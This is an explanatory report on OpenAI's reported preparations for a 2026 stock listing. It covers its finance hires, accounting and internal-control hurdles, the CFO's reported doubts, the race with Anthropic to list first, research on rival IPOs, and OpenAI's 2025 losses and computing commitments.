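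The hiring of chief accounting officer Ajmere Dale and corporate business finance officer Cynthia Gaylor was the easiest part of the story for outsiders to check. The hires show that OpenAI was building the staff a listed company needs, but it would have needed the same people to go public in 2027.

The worry about Anthropic is harder to confirm because it concerns what executives said in private. It was at least reasonable, since Anthropic was openly discussing a 2026 listing with its financial partners, and the Journal thought whichever listed first would be more likely to attract investors who wanted shares in a generative AI company, according to Digital Today.

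#### The obstacles

The Journal warned that a listing by the end of the year would be hard for such a fast-growing company, particularly with Google competing for ChatGPT's users. During its code red over that competition, OpenAI temporarily postponed work on advertising and e-commerce to free up staff, Rogelberg reported. Both could have brought in new revenue to show investors in an S-1.

Altman expected to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time. A listed company has to account to its shareholders for revenue it delays by switching projects, whereas a private company can switch with little explanation.

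OpenAI had also recently changed its management team, according to Asia Business Daily. The Journal expected Altman to hand some duties to Fidji Simo, the former Instacart chief executive who ran OpenAI's product and business teams. That would suit Altman if he did not want to run a public company, but investors would need to know who was actually running OpenAI.

The last obstacle was the upcoming trial in Musk's lawsuit, in which he sought up to $134 billion, more than a quarter of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation.

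### What was new in January

The main news was the earlier date. OODA Loop's summary describes OpenAI as accelerating its plans, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody had reported which part of 2027 OpenAI had previously been aiming for. The date could have moved by a few weeks or by more than a year.

The sources in October 2025 had said that OpenAI might file as soon as the second half of 2026, which could have been early enough for a fourth-quarter listing. That was the fast version of the plan at the time. By January, the Journal's sources were saying that OpenAI was working toward a fourth-quarter listing.

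The talks with banks were a small further step, and OpenAI could still easily have dropped the idea of going public. The Journal described the talks as informal, and accounts of its story mention no formally hired underwriter, SEC filing or board decision.

The press did not report more formal work until almost four months later. On May 20, 2026, a source said that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a draft prospectus, according to Reuters' *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (2026). In January the company was probably still in the planning stage before the kickoff meeting, so the Journal's story was good evidence of what OpenAI intended but gave little reason to believe the company would be ready in time.

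### First reactions

The day after the Journal's story, Nolan wrote in Fortune that an OpenAI IPO would test investors' faith in the AI boom. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2030, so buyers would have to accept years of losses. Nolan argued that a successful offering would mean the boom could continue, while a poor one would mean investors had reached the limit of their tolerance for "hype over fundamentals".

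Nolan cited an HSBC estimate that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, even if its revenue reached $213 billion. An IPO that raised $60 billion would cover less than a third of that gap. Nolan expected the listing to add to the $100 billion private round rather than replace it, and the two together would cover about three-quarters of the gap.

Unprofitable companies have gone public successfully before. Amazon listed in 1997 and lost money for years afterward while it put growth first. But Nolan pointed out that Amazon was not burning through billions of dollars a year then, which makes it a poor guide to how investors would treat OpenAI.

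A high price for OpenAI's shares could reflect scarcity as much as investors' tolerance for losses or confidence in the company's finances. By Nolan's own account, few listed companies were mainly AI businesses, apart from the chipmaker Nvidia and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Many investors might therefore want OpenAI's shares, but only a small portion of the shares would trade at first.

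Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI to IPO in Q4* reported that small investors were already interested. It also described $1 trillion as OpenAI's target valuation, citing earlier reports. In October, Reuters' sources had said only that an IPO might value the company at up to that much.

Two South Korean outlets focused on what OpenAI could gain from a listing. Korea Economic Daily's *OpenAI preparing for a Q4 IPO* contrasted the company with Google and Meta, which can fund AI with steady profits from other businesses, and concluded that a timely IPO could be pivotal for OpenAI. Asia Business Daily expected a listing to help restore confidence in OpenAI's financial health. A listing could do so only if the audited accounts were better than investors feared, which outsiders could not know in January.

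Nolan also suggested that an early IPO would help OpenAI keep its staff, since few people want to leave just before they can sell their shares. This is plausible, but the October sale had already let employees cash out, and a standard lock-up would make them wait about six months after the listing. The advantage might not last. Nolan noted that people who joined after the IPO would receive stock options instead of pre-IPO shares, and those options could become worthless if the share price fell.

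## The finance team hired for a listing

Chief accounting officer Ajmere Dale and corporate business finance officer Cynthia Gaylor, the two finance executives the Journal named in January, had both worked at listed companies, and Gaylor had taken one through an IPO. But OpenAI still had a lot of accounting work to do before it could list, and in April the press reported that chief financial officer Sarah Friar thought 2026 was too early.

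### Where Dale and Gaylor came from

Dale came from the payments company Block, formerly Square. He had joined it as chief accounting officer in August 2016 after serving as corporate controller of the solar company SolarCity (Square, 2016). Square had gone public the year before, so Dale's main experience was in running the accounts of an already listed company.

He was still at Block when the Journal published its story. His resignation took effect on February 26, according to Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 in June, so he had at most about four months to work on it. Other people must have done much of the work on OpenAI's past accounts.

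Gaylor spent 18 years as a technology investment banker and then worked on corporate development at Twitter, according to *DocuSign's CFO sees 'green field opportunity'* (Estrada, 2021). As chief financial officer of Pivotal Software, she led its IPO and later its sale to VMware, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, where she was a senior advisor. She joined the board of DocuSign, an electronic signature company that was already public, and chaired its audit committee. She was DocuSign's chief financial officer from 2020 to 2023. The exact date she started at OpenAI is unclear.

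Both very probably report to Friar, who announced their appointments on LinkedIn. Mike Liberatore, who has a comparable job as business finance officer for AI infrastructure, reports to her, according to CFO Dive.

Friar joined OpenAI in June 2024. She had been chief financial officer of Square when it went public in 2015 and chief executive of the neighborhood network Nextdoor when it listed in 2021, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Sarah Friar*. She and Dale had worked together at Square for more than two years.

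The January hires were weak evidence of when OpenAI would list, because it had long been recruiting people with this kind of experience. By June 2025, it was advertising on Glynn Capital's job board for a manager to get its financial controls ready for "public-company standards". A private company trying to raise more than $100 billion also needs reliable accounts and someone to deal with investors. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was adding finance specialists at the same time.

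### Three years of accounts

To list in the fourth quarter of 2026, OpenAI would need audited accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025, three years that ended before Dale arrived. A company's principal accounting officer must still sign the S-1, along with the chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors. Investors can sue the signers over a serious misstatement, although a signer who investigated carefully has a defense. Dale therefore had a personal reason to check his predecessors' work.

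#### When revenue counts

Under US accounting rules, a company counts revenue as it delivers a service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a business pays $1,200 on October 1 for a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI can count only $300 as revenue that year.

Sales through partners are harder to account for. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models, and the cloud company passes $20 to OpenAI. If OpenAI controls the service until the customer receives it, OpenAI is the seller and reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. If the cloud company controls it, OpenAI reports $20 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but the revenue is five times as high in the first case. OpenAI's reported annualized revenue was corrected from $70 billion to about $50 billion in October 2026 because of this choice.

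Discounts and payments to customers raise similar problems. If OpenAI signs a $10 million contract and gives the customer $2 million toward the cost of adopting its products, it can usually count only $8 million as revenue.

OpenAI has advertised for a director of technical accounting to settle such questions, including those about credits, shared revenue and deals with several parties. The director would help shape contracts before anyone signs them. A small change in who sets the price or is responsible for the service can change how much revenue OpenAI reports.

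#### Shares for staff

When a company awards an employee $400,000 worth of shares, earned over four years, it normally records a cost of $100,000 a year. It bases that cost on the shares' value on the day of the award, even if the price later doubles.

A private company has no daily market price, so it has to estimate what its shares are worth. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between October 2025 and March 2026, so if it had used the October price for shares it awarded in February, it might have recorded far too small a cost. The SEC asks about cheap stock to catch this kind of error.

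The switch from capped interests to ordinary shares adds to the accountants' work because it came near the end of the three-year period. They have to value both and explain the change to investors, who will want to compare one year with the next.

#### Contracts for computing power

In April 2026, the Journal put OpenAI's future spending commitments at about $600 billion. How much of this appears as debt in OpenAI's accounts depends partly on whether each contract is a lease.

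Suppose OpenAI agrees to pay $1 billion a year for ten years for computing power. If the contract gives it control of a particular data center, the contract is probably a lease. OpenAI must then record a debt when the data center opens, equal to the present value of the payments, which is about $7.4 billion at an interest rate of 6 percent. If OpenAI instead buys capacity from a pool of machines that the supplier controls, it records the cost as it uses the service and describes the remaining commitment in the notes to its accounts. OpenAI looks far more indebted under the lease, even though the payments are the same.

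Another OpenAI job advertisement, *Senior Manager, Technical Accounting, Compute Infrastructure*, covers leases, power contracts, strategic investments and consolidation, which means deciding whether OpenAI has to include another company's accounts in its own. For example, if OpenAI effectively controlled a venture that borrowed money to build data centers, it might have to report all of the venture's debt.

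### Controls that executives must certify

Internal controls are checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A company might have one employee order servers, another confirm that they arrived and a third approve the payment. OpenAI's controls team works on purchasing, payroll, revenue, infrastructure spending and the monthly closing of the books, according to OpenAI's *Manager, Revenue Risk & Compliance (FRM)*.

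After a listing, Altman and Friar would have to certify OpenAI's financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime, and they would rely on hundreds of people to record contracts and payments correctly.

The law lets new public companies leave management's formal assessment of the controls, and the auditor's opinion on them, out of their first annual report. If OpenAI had listed in December 2026, it would not have needed either until early 2028. A listing in spring 2027 would move that deadline to early 2029, because OpenAI's first annual report would then cover 2027.

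A company can therefore go public before it has finished this work. But if it knows of a serious weakness in its controls, it generally has to disclose the weakness in its S-1, and investors may then pay less for the shares.

OpenAI was still recruiting for this work in mid-2026. One opening was for a manager to lead its "IT SOX readiness", which means preparing its finance and personnel systems for the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. The advertisements suggest that Dale had not inherited a finished system, but they do not show how far along OpenAI was, since listed companies also hire for such jobs.

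### One account for all investors

Gaylor's job covers corporate finance, long-range planning, capital strategy and investor relations. Before a listing, people who do this work help decide how much money to raise and prepare the forecasts that executives and bankers rely on. They must also make sure the S-1, the road show and the later quarterly reports describe the business the same way.

As a private company, OpenAI has had more freedom to share information with investors without publishing it. In spring 2026 it told investors in a memo that it had secured more computing capacity than Anthropic, and the public learned of this because the Journal saw the memo. After a listing, the SEC's Regulation FD would stop OpenAI from giving important information to selected investors or analysts without also publishing it.

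OpenAI would also have to choose carefully which performance measures to report. If its S-1 includes the number of weekly ChatGPT users, investors will expect that number every quarter, even when growth slows. If it reports an adjusted operating loss, it must also show the closest standard measure and explain the difference. Gaylor has relevant experience from DocuSign, where she was responsible for investor relations, accounting and financial planning.

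### Friar's reported doubts about 2026

On April 5, 2026, The Information reported that Friar had told some colleagues earlier in the year that OpenAI would not be ready for an IPO in 2026. She pointed to the organizational and procedural work the company still had to do, according to Notebookcheck's account of a Reuters story. She was also worried about OpenAI's spending commitments. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions.

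The Journal gave a more specific account on April 27, also from unnamed people. Friar had told executives and directors that OpenAI needed better internal controls and was not yet ready to meet the reporting standards for public companies. Some of the Journal's sources said Altman wanted to go public sooner. *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO* (Low, 2026) reproduced the story.

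Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement that "this is ridiculous" and that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The next day, OpenAI denied that the two had fallen out over computing resources. It also called the Journal's report "prime clickbait", according to Capital Brief.

These replies left the question of the IPO date open. "This is ridiculous" could refer to the whole story, but the only disagreement Altman and Friar specifically denied was about computing power. They did not say that OpenAI's controls were ready or that Friar supported a 2026 listing.

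The reports about Friar's view are credible but unconfirmed. The two outlets gave similar reasons for her doubts, but they may have shared some sources. Her reported concern about controls also fits OpenAI's continued hiring. In August she told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

Altman could reasonably have argued that OpenAI should list while investors were eager and finish its controls afterward, since the law allows this. Friar had good reason to be more cautious, because she would have to certify the accounts within months of the listing, and an early correction could damage investors' trust and lead to lawsuits.

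The Information also reported that Altman had left Friar out of important financial meetings. *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026) describes her absence from one of them as "notable and awkward" because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same subject. Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo rather than to Altman. If the report is accurate, this is a practical problem for a listing, because a finance chief who misses discussions of large deals may not learn of terms that affect the accounts.

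Martin Peers of The Information doubted that Altman and Friar could credibly present an IPO to investors together. He thought Friar looked at risk of being replaced.

### Changes later in 2026

Friar instead gained responsibilities while OpenAI was preparing and revising its draft S-1. When Simo went on medical leave in April, Friar began sharing oversight of business and operations with strategy chief Jason Kwon and revenue chief Denise Dresser, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Simo gave up her full-time job in July, and Friar, Kwon and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, divided her duties, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role*.

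Dresser announced her departure in August, less than a year after she joined. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that her replacement was Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Investors in an IPO would want to hear from the person responsible for sales to businesses, even though a revenue chief does not prepare the accounts. Rajic would have had only a few months to learn the business before a fourth-quarter listing.

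OpenAI was also still building its treasury department, which manages its cash and borrowing. In August it was advertising for a *Head of Treasury Markets* to oversee its investments and debt and protect the company against changes in interest and exchange rates.

Friar was still chief financial officer in early December. She told an audience in San Francisco that investors asked her most about trust and how OpenAI would make money from its products, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026).

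## Why OpenAI wanted to list before Anthropic

OpenAI's executives worried privately that Anthropic would list first, but accounts of the Journal's January story do not give their reasons. Journalists and analysts have suggested several, most of them based on the same comparison of the two companies. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, but its sales were catching up and it expected to break even two years earlier.

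### The two companies in January 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest completed valuation | $500 billion (October 2025) | $183 billion (September 2025) |
| Valuation in new funding talks | $830 billion, probably including the new money | $350 billion before the new money |
| Expected revenue for 2025 | $13 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | More than $20 billion | About $9 billion |
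| Share of revenue from businesses | About 40% | About 80% |
| Expected cash burn in 2026, as a share of revenue | 57% | About 33% |
| Expected cash burn in 2027, as a share of revenue | 57% | 9% |
| Expected break-even | 2030 | 2028 |

The annualized figures come from the companies themselves. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) put OpenAI's at more than $20 billion, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic gave its figure in a statement that LatestLY (2026) reproduced. The forecasts come from documents that both companies showed investors in the summer of 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's November 2025 story *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI*.

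OpenAI was still far ahead in sales, but its lead was shrinking. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 turned out to be nearly $4.6 billion, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), so OpenAI probably took in almost three times as much. By the end of the year, OpenAI's annualized revenue was only a little more than twice Anthropic's. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic might well pass OpenAI in revenue within a year (Fortune, 2026).

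Anthropic's accounting makes the gap look somewhat smaller than it was. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, while its competitors count only their own share (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026). For example, if half of Anthropic's $9 billion in annualized revenue came through cloud companies that kept 20 percent of those sales, the total would have been $8.1 billion under OpenAI's method.

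The two companies also had different customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that Friar later told shareholders OpenAI had "entered the year at 60-40", with consumers the larger group. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and stayed out of image and video generation, which needs much more computing power. This is partly why Anthropic expected its costs to grow more in line with its revenue.

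Both break-even dates were uncertain. OpenAI made its forecast before it signed a series of large computing deals, so its losses were likely to be higher than the documents showed. Early in 2026 Anthropic raised its revenue forecast to as much as $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027. But its costs were rising even faster, and it delayed its forecast for positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028, according to The Information. By May it expected an operating profit for the June quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*. In January, though, investors still assumed a two-year gap between the companies' break-even dates.

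### Anthropic's preparations

Anthropic began visible work on an IPO before OpenAI did. On December 2, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini for a listing that could come as early as 2026. The firm had worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft, according to *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025). Anthropic replied that it had not decided when or whether to go public, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Wilson Sonsini as counsel, which confirms that Anthropic hired the firm.

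Anthropic was also adding to its finance team. The Decoder names two of the new hires: Kevin Chang, a former investor at the private equity firm Blackstone, and Andrew Zloto. They probably reported to Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. Rao had also worked at Blackstone and had helped Airbnb raise more than $10 billion, partly through its IPO, according to Fortune.

In early January, Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By the end of the month, the Journal's sources thought the round could be larger, as Oninvest's *Developer ChatGPT is rushing to IPO in 2026 ahead of Antrophic* (2026) recounts. The round closed on February 12 at $30 billion, which made an IPO less urgent for Anthropic.

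Anthropic had hired its lawyers and was telling financial partners that it was open to a 2026 listing, so OpenAI's executives had good reason to take the possibility seriously. But this doesn't prove that Anthropic was ahead, and both companies were probably still in the planning stage.

### Arguments for listing first

#### Demand for shares in an AI company

In January 2026, small investors who wanted to own part of a leading AI developer could buy shares in Alphabet or Microsoft, but they would mostly be buying a stake in advertising, cloud services and software. Nolan suggested that if OpenAI listed before Anthropic, it could capture most of the pent-up demand for companies that do only AI, especially among small investors. OpenAI was well placed to attract them because so many people use ChatGPT. In April, Friar said that small investors would get a portion of the shares in OpenAI's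 IPO (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales*).

The argument depends on this demand being limited. Suppose a fund is willing to put $1 billion into AI developers and spends all of it on OpenAI's shares. When Anthropic lists two months later, the fund has nothing left for it. If the fund is content to hold only OpenAI, OpenAI has gained a lasting advantage. But if the fund prefers to own both, it will sell half of its OpenAI shares to buy Anthropic's. OpenAI would keep the money from its IPO, but the selling would push down its share price.

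Nobody knew how much money investors would put into new listings. Kyle Stanford, an analyst at PitchBook, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could either open up the market for other IPOs or absorb all the available money. If they opened it up, there would be enough buyers for both AI companies, and which one listed first would matter much less.

#### Choosing the measures

No company like OpenAI or Anthropic had ever listed, so investors had no agreed way to value one. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for the quality of its business and OpenAI 4.8, but three of the five parts of Anthropic's score depended on information the company had not yet published.

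Analysts would build their first models around the figures in the first S-1, then ask the other company for the same ones. OpenAI would probably have emphasized its hundreds of millions of weekly users. Anthropic could point to more than 500 customers that each spent over $1 million a year, a number it published in February (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said that investors would soon show whether they saw AI as a consumer or an enterprise business. He did not think Claude could compete as a consumer product, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

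This advantage is fairly small. OpenAI could choose which user numbers to put on the first page, but large investors would look first at its revenue, losses and cash flow, and it could not choose how to report those.

#### Avoiding an unflattering comparison

If Anthropic listed first, OpenAI's executives would spend their road show explaining why their company needed so much more cash. Private investors already seemed to value the two companies at similar multiples of revenue. In funding talks, Anthropic's valuation was $350 billion, about 39 times its annualized revenue, and OpenAI's was about $730 billion pre-money, or roughly 36 times.

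At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $780 billion in January, well below the $1 trillion reported in the press. OpenAI could close that gap by growing before the IPO, but if Anthropic were already listed, buyers could cite its daily market price when arguing over OpenAI's valuation. If Anthropic's multiple fell to 25, for example, they could argue that OpenAI's should be no higher.

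Listing first would only have postponed the problem. The professional investors who buy most of an IPO could already read about both companies' forecasts in the Journal, and once Anthropic listed, they could have compared the two share prices every day. OpenAI would have kept the cash it raised at the higher price, but employees still under a lock-up might have gained nothing.

#### Pay for staff

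Both companies compete for the same researchers and pay them heavily in shares, especially OpenAI. Nolan thought an approaching IPO could attract new staff as well as retain existing ones, because people who joined shortly before it might receive shares they could soon sell.

The order of listing matters for hiring if one company's shares are easy to sell and the other's are not. Suppose both offer a researcher $1 million in shares. She can sell the listed company's shares as she earns them, but with the private company she has to wait until it arranges a sale, and may then be able to sell only some of them. So she may reasonably prefer the listed company, or ask the private one for more.

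Both companies were already arranging large sales of employees' shares. Anthropic organized one worth $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026). While such sales continued, neither company was likely to lose many employees by delaying its IPO a few months.

### Arguments for letting Anthropic go first

If OpenAI listed first, Anthropic could read its accounts while keeping its own private. It would learn how much OpenAI earned on each part of its business and where OpenAI could afford to cut prices. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's later filing gave its quarterly profit margins and disclosed that five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, details that a competitor's sales team could use. Anthropic's advantage would last only a few months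 if it listed soon after OpenAI, but OpenAI could not be sure of that.

Anthropic would also learn from OpenAI's listing what public investors were willing to pay. If OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares and their price rose 20 percent on the first day, it would have sold shares for $50 billion that investors then valued at $60 billion. Anthropic could then ask for a higher price. If OpenAI's shares fell instead, Anthropic could delay its own listing. Twitter reportedly delayed its listing by several months after Facebook's shares fell in 2012.

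The second company to list would also benefit from what its bankers learned on the first offering. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley appear on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, and both were reportedly working with OpenAI by May.

The last argument is that growth matters far more than listing first. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled in 2025. A company that triples its revenue in a year grows by about 32 percent every three months. If investors keep paying the same multiple of revenue, waiting three months makes the company worth about a third more, and listing first would have to be very valuable to outweigh that. But waiting can lower the company's value if growth slows or investors lose interest in AI, so a company that expects either has a good reason to list quickly, whatever its competitor does.

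### Research on rival IPOs

Economists have found that companies react to their competitors' listings. In *IPO Peer Effects*, Aghamolla and Thakor (2021) studied drug developers, which also spend heavily for years before they earn much. They treated companies as direct competitors if their projects targeted the same diseases. They found that a private company was significantly more likely to go public after a direct competitor had recently done so. This held after they accounted for periods when the whole market was favorable, and the effect was concentrated in the more competitive areas of research.

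In *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?*, a summary of this work, Aghamolla and Thakor (2021) attribute much of the effect to the large sums an IPO raises, which companies need to keep up in development. Their results make OpenAI's reported worry plausible. They also suggest that other AI companies would soon follow whichever one listed first, but they do not show that the companies that listed first did better.

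*IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, a theoretical paper by Chemmanur and He, gives one reason a company might want to list before a competitor. In its model, two competitors expect a boom in their industry, and one uses capital more productively. Going public is costly, but it lets a company raise money more cheaply than it could privately. This advantage was probably smaller than usual in January 2026, because private investors were offering both OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars.

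*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that listed companies' share prices fell when a competitor completed an IPO and rose when a competitor withdrew one. Their operating performance also declined significantly after a successful IPO in their industry. The paper's explanation is that the newly listed company gains money, the underwriters' endorsement and an advantage from its specialist knowledge.

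These results can support arguments for or against listing first. If an IPO strengthens a company against its competitors, OpenAI would want to list before Anthropic. But the companies that lost value in the study were already publicly traded. If OpenAI had listed in October, it would have been in their position when Anthropic followed.

Later work suggests that the IPOs themselves were often not the cause. *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2020) used a model of how companies in an industry compete over time to separate the effect of an IPO from changes that were coming anyway. It found that industry trends explained most of the changes in competitors' performance. Companies tend to list when their industry is near a turning point, and their competitors would have struggled regardless. In some cases, however, the IPO did make the company a stronger competitor. An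 IPO that raised $60 billion could plausibly do the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on buying computing power ahead of demand.

The research gives OpenAI a reason to watch Anthropic's plans but little reason to rush. Listing a few months earlier was probably worth less than having another good quarter or finishing its financial controls.

### What would show whether the order mattered

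The best test of the demand argument is how much investors pay for each dollar of revenue. If the second company to list is growing as fast as the first but sells at a much lower multiple of revenue, buyers may have run short of money. Heavy selling of the first company's shares to buy the second's would also suggest a shortage. If both companies' shares sell easily at similar multiples, there was enough demand for both.

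The argument about comparisons is easiest to test when Anthropic publishes its accounts. If investors lower their valuation of OpenAI within days, with no news about OpenAI, the comparison has hurt it. If OpenAI's valuation moves mainly with its own sales, costs and models, its results matter more than which company lists first. The argument about staff would be supported if researchers left the private company for the listed one and gave easily sold shares as a reason.

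Share prices alone would be a poor guide, because the whole market can rise or fall between two listings. A postponed IPO would also be inconclusive. The company might have postponed because its competitor had taken the available money, or equally because it lacked audited accounts or had missed its revenue targets.

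## Losses, computing contracts and private funding, January to May 2026

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and had announced plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power by 2033. Its losses were larger than the public knew when the Journal published its story in January 2026. In March it raised $122 billion privately, so it did not need an IPO to pay its bills that year. But the new investors bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and an IPO at a lower share price would leave them with a loss.

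### Revenue and losses in 2025

In investor documents from the summer of 2025, OpenAI estimated its spending that year at roughly $22 billion and its sales at $13 billion. It also forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028 and a profit by 2030, according to Fortune (2025).

On February 20, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had taken in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $8 billion. The $8 billion is almost certainly cash burn, because OpenAI's running costs were several times larger. Some later articles called the $8 billion OpenAI's loss for the year, which made the company look much closer to breaking even than it was.

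In June, the blogger Ed Zitron published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The *Financial Times* independently verified them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
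| Cost of providing the service | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative costs | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

OpenAI's net loss grew almost eightfold, but this exaggerates how much the business deteriorated because the loss includes part of a $41.55 billion noncash charge. OpenAI recorded the charge in the year of its restructuring, for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and a warrant. The operating loss, which is a better guide, grew 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

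By some measures, OpenAI's finances were improving. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37 in 2024, and the cost of providing its service fell from 72 percent of revenue to 57 percent. But even without the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development, OpenAI would have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in 2025, largely because of its spending on sales and marketing.

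OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, half of its total costs. About $10.6 billion of that counted as research and development, and about $6 billion as the cost of providing the service. Zitron thinks the research and development portion was mostly the cost of training models.

The operating loss was more than twice the reported cash burn. If OpenAI took in $13 billion and burned $8 billion, it paid out about $21 billion in cash, while its accounts showed $34 billion of costs. Share awards to staff probably explain much of the difference. heise online's *OpenAI Before the IPO* put them at an average of about $1.5 million per employee.

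The company expected to burn more cash in 2026. By April it was forecasting a cash burn of $25 billion against a revenue target of $30 billion, The Decoder reported, citing the Journal. That is 83 percent of revenue, up from the 57 percent forecast in documents from the previous summer.

### The $1.4 trillion of computing power

OpenAI said it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described this as a plan for about eight years, which would run to 2033. The company has not published a full list of the contracts behind the figure. The table shows the main deals that OpenAI, its suppliers or the press have described.

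| Supplier | Size | Period | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years | Cloud contract, reported by the press |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | No end date published | Commitment to buy cloud services |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Seven years | Cloud contract |
| Amazon, added in February 2026 | $100 billion | Eight years | Expansion of the cloud contract |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Three cloud contracts |
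| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | Several years | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Several years, from late 2026 | Chip supply agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Through 2029 | Plan for custom chips |

The cloud deals are the firmest part of the total. RTÉ gives the terms of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon deals, and Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* also describes the Oracle deal as a five-year agreement. These deals and CoreWeave's contracts came to about $610 billion at the end of 2025. The expansion of the Amazon deal raised this to about $710 billion.

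The chip deals were much less definite, because they specify an amount of electrical power rather than a price. Nvidia described its deal to investors as a "strategic partnership". The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of one gigawatt of computing capacity at about $50 billion. At that price, $1.4 trillion would pay for 28 gigawatts. That is close to the roughly 30 gigawatts that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* counted across the main suppliers.

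The venture capitalist Tunguz added up the announced deals and reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, $250 billion short of $1.4 trillion. The cloud contracts account for $610 billion of that total, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for the remaining $540 billion or so. Tunguz had to estimate the yearly payments from announced terms and construction schedules. The total may count some computing power twice, because cloud companies buy Nvidia chips to serve OpenAI.

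OpenAI may have some room to buy less computing capacity than its signed contracts specify. The investor Gene Munster told Fortune (2026) that the contracts depend on how fast OpenAI grows. Most of the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI would owe if it wanted less capacity.

#### What the plan would cost each year

Over eight years, $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Payments would start lower and rise, because suppliers had yet to build many of the data centers. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

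In February 2026, OpenAI began telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. CNBC and Reuters reported this, citing an unnamed source. OpenAI also forecast more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030.

The new figure is 57 percent lower than the old one, partly because it covers a shorter period. At an even pace, the old plan would have cost $875 billion from 2026 through 2030, so the new plan is 31 percent smaller over those years. The bank HSBC assumed a slower start and estimated that the old plan would cost $792 billion by 2030, which makes the cut 24 percent.

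The $600 billion is also close to the value of the cloud contracts that OpenAI had signed by the end of 2025, so the figure may leave out chip plans that were never firm, rather than contracts that were canceled. This is uncertain because some of the cloud contracts run beyond 2030.

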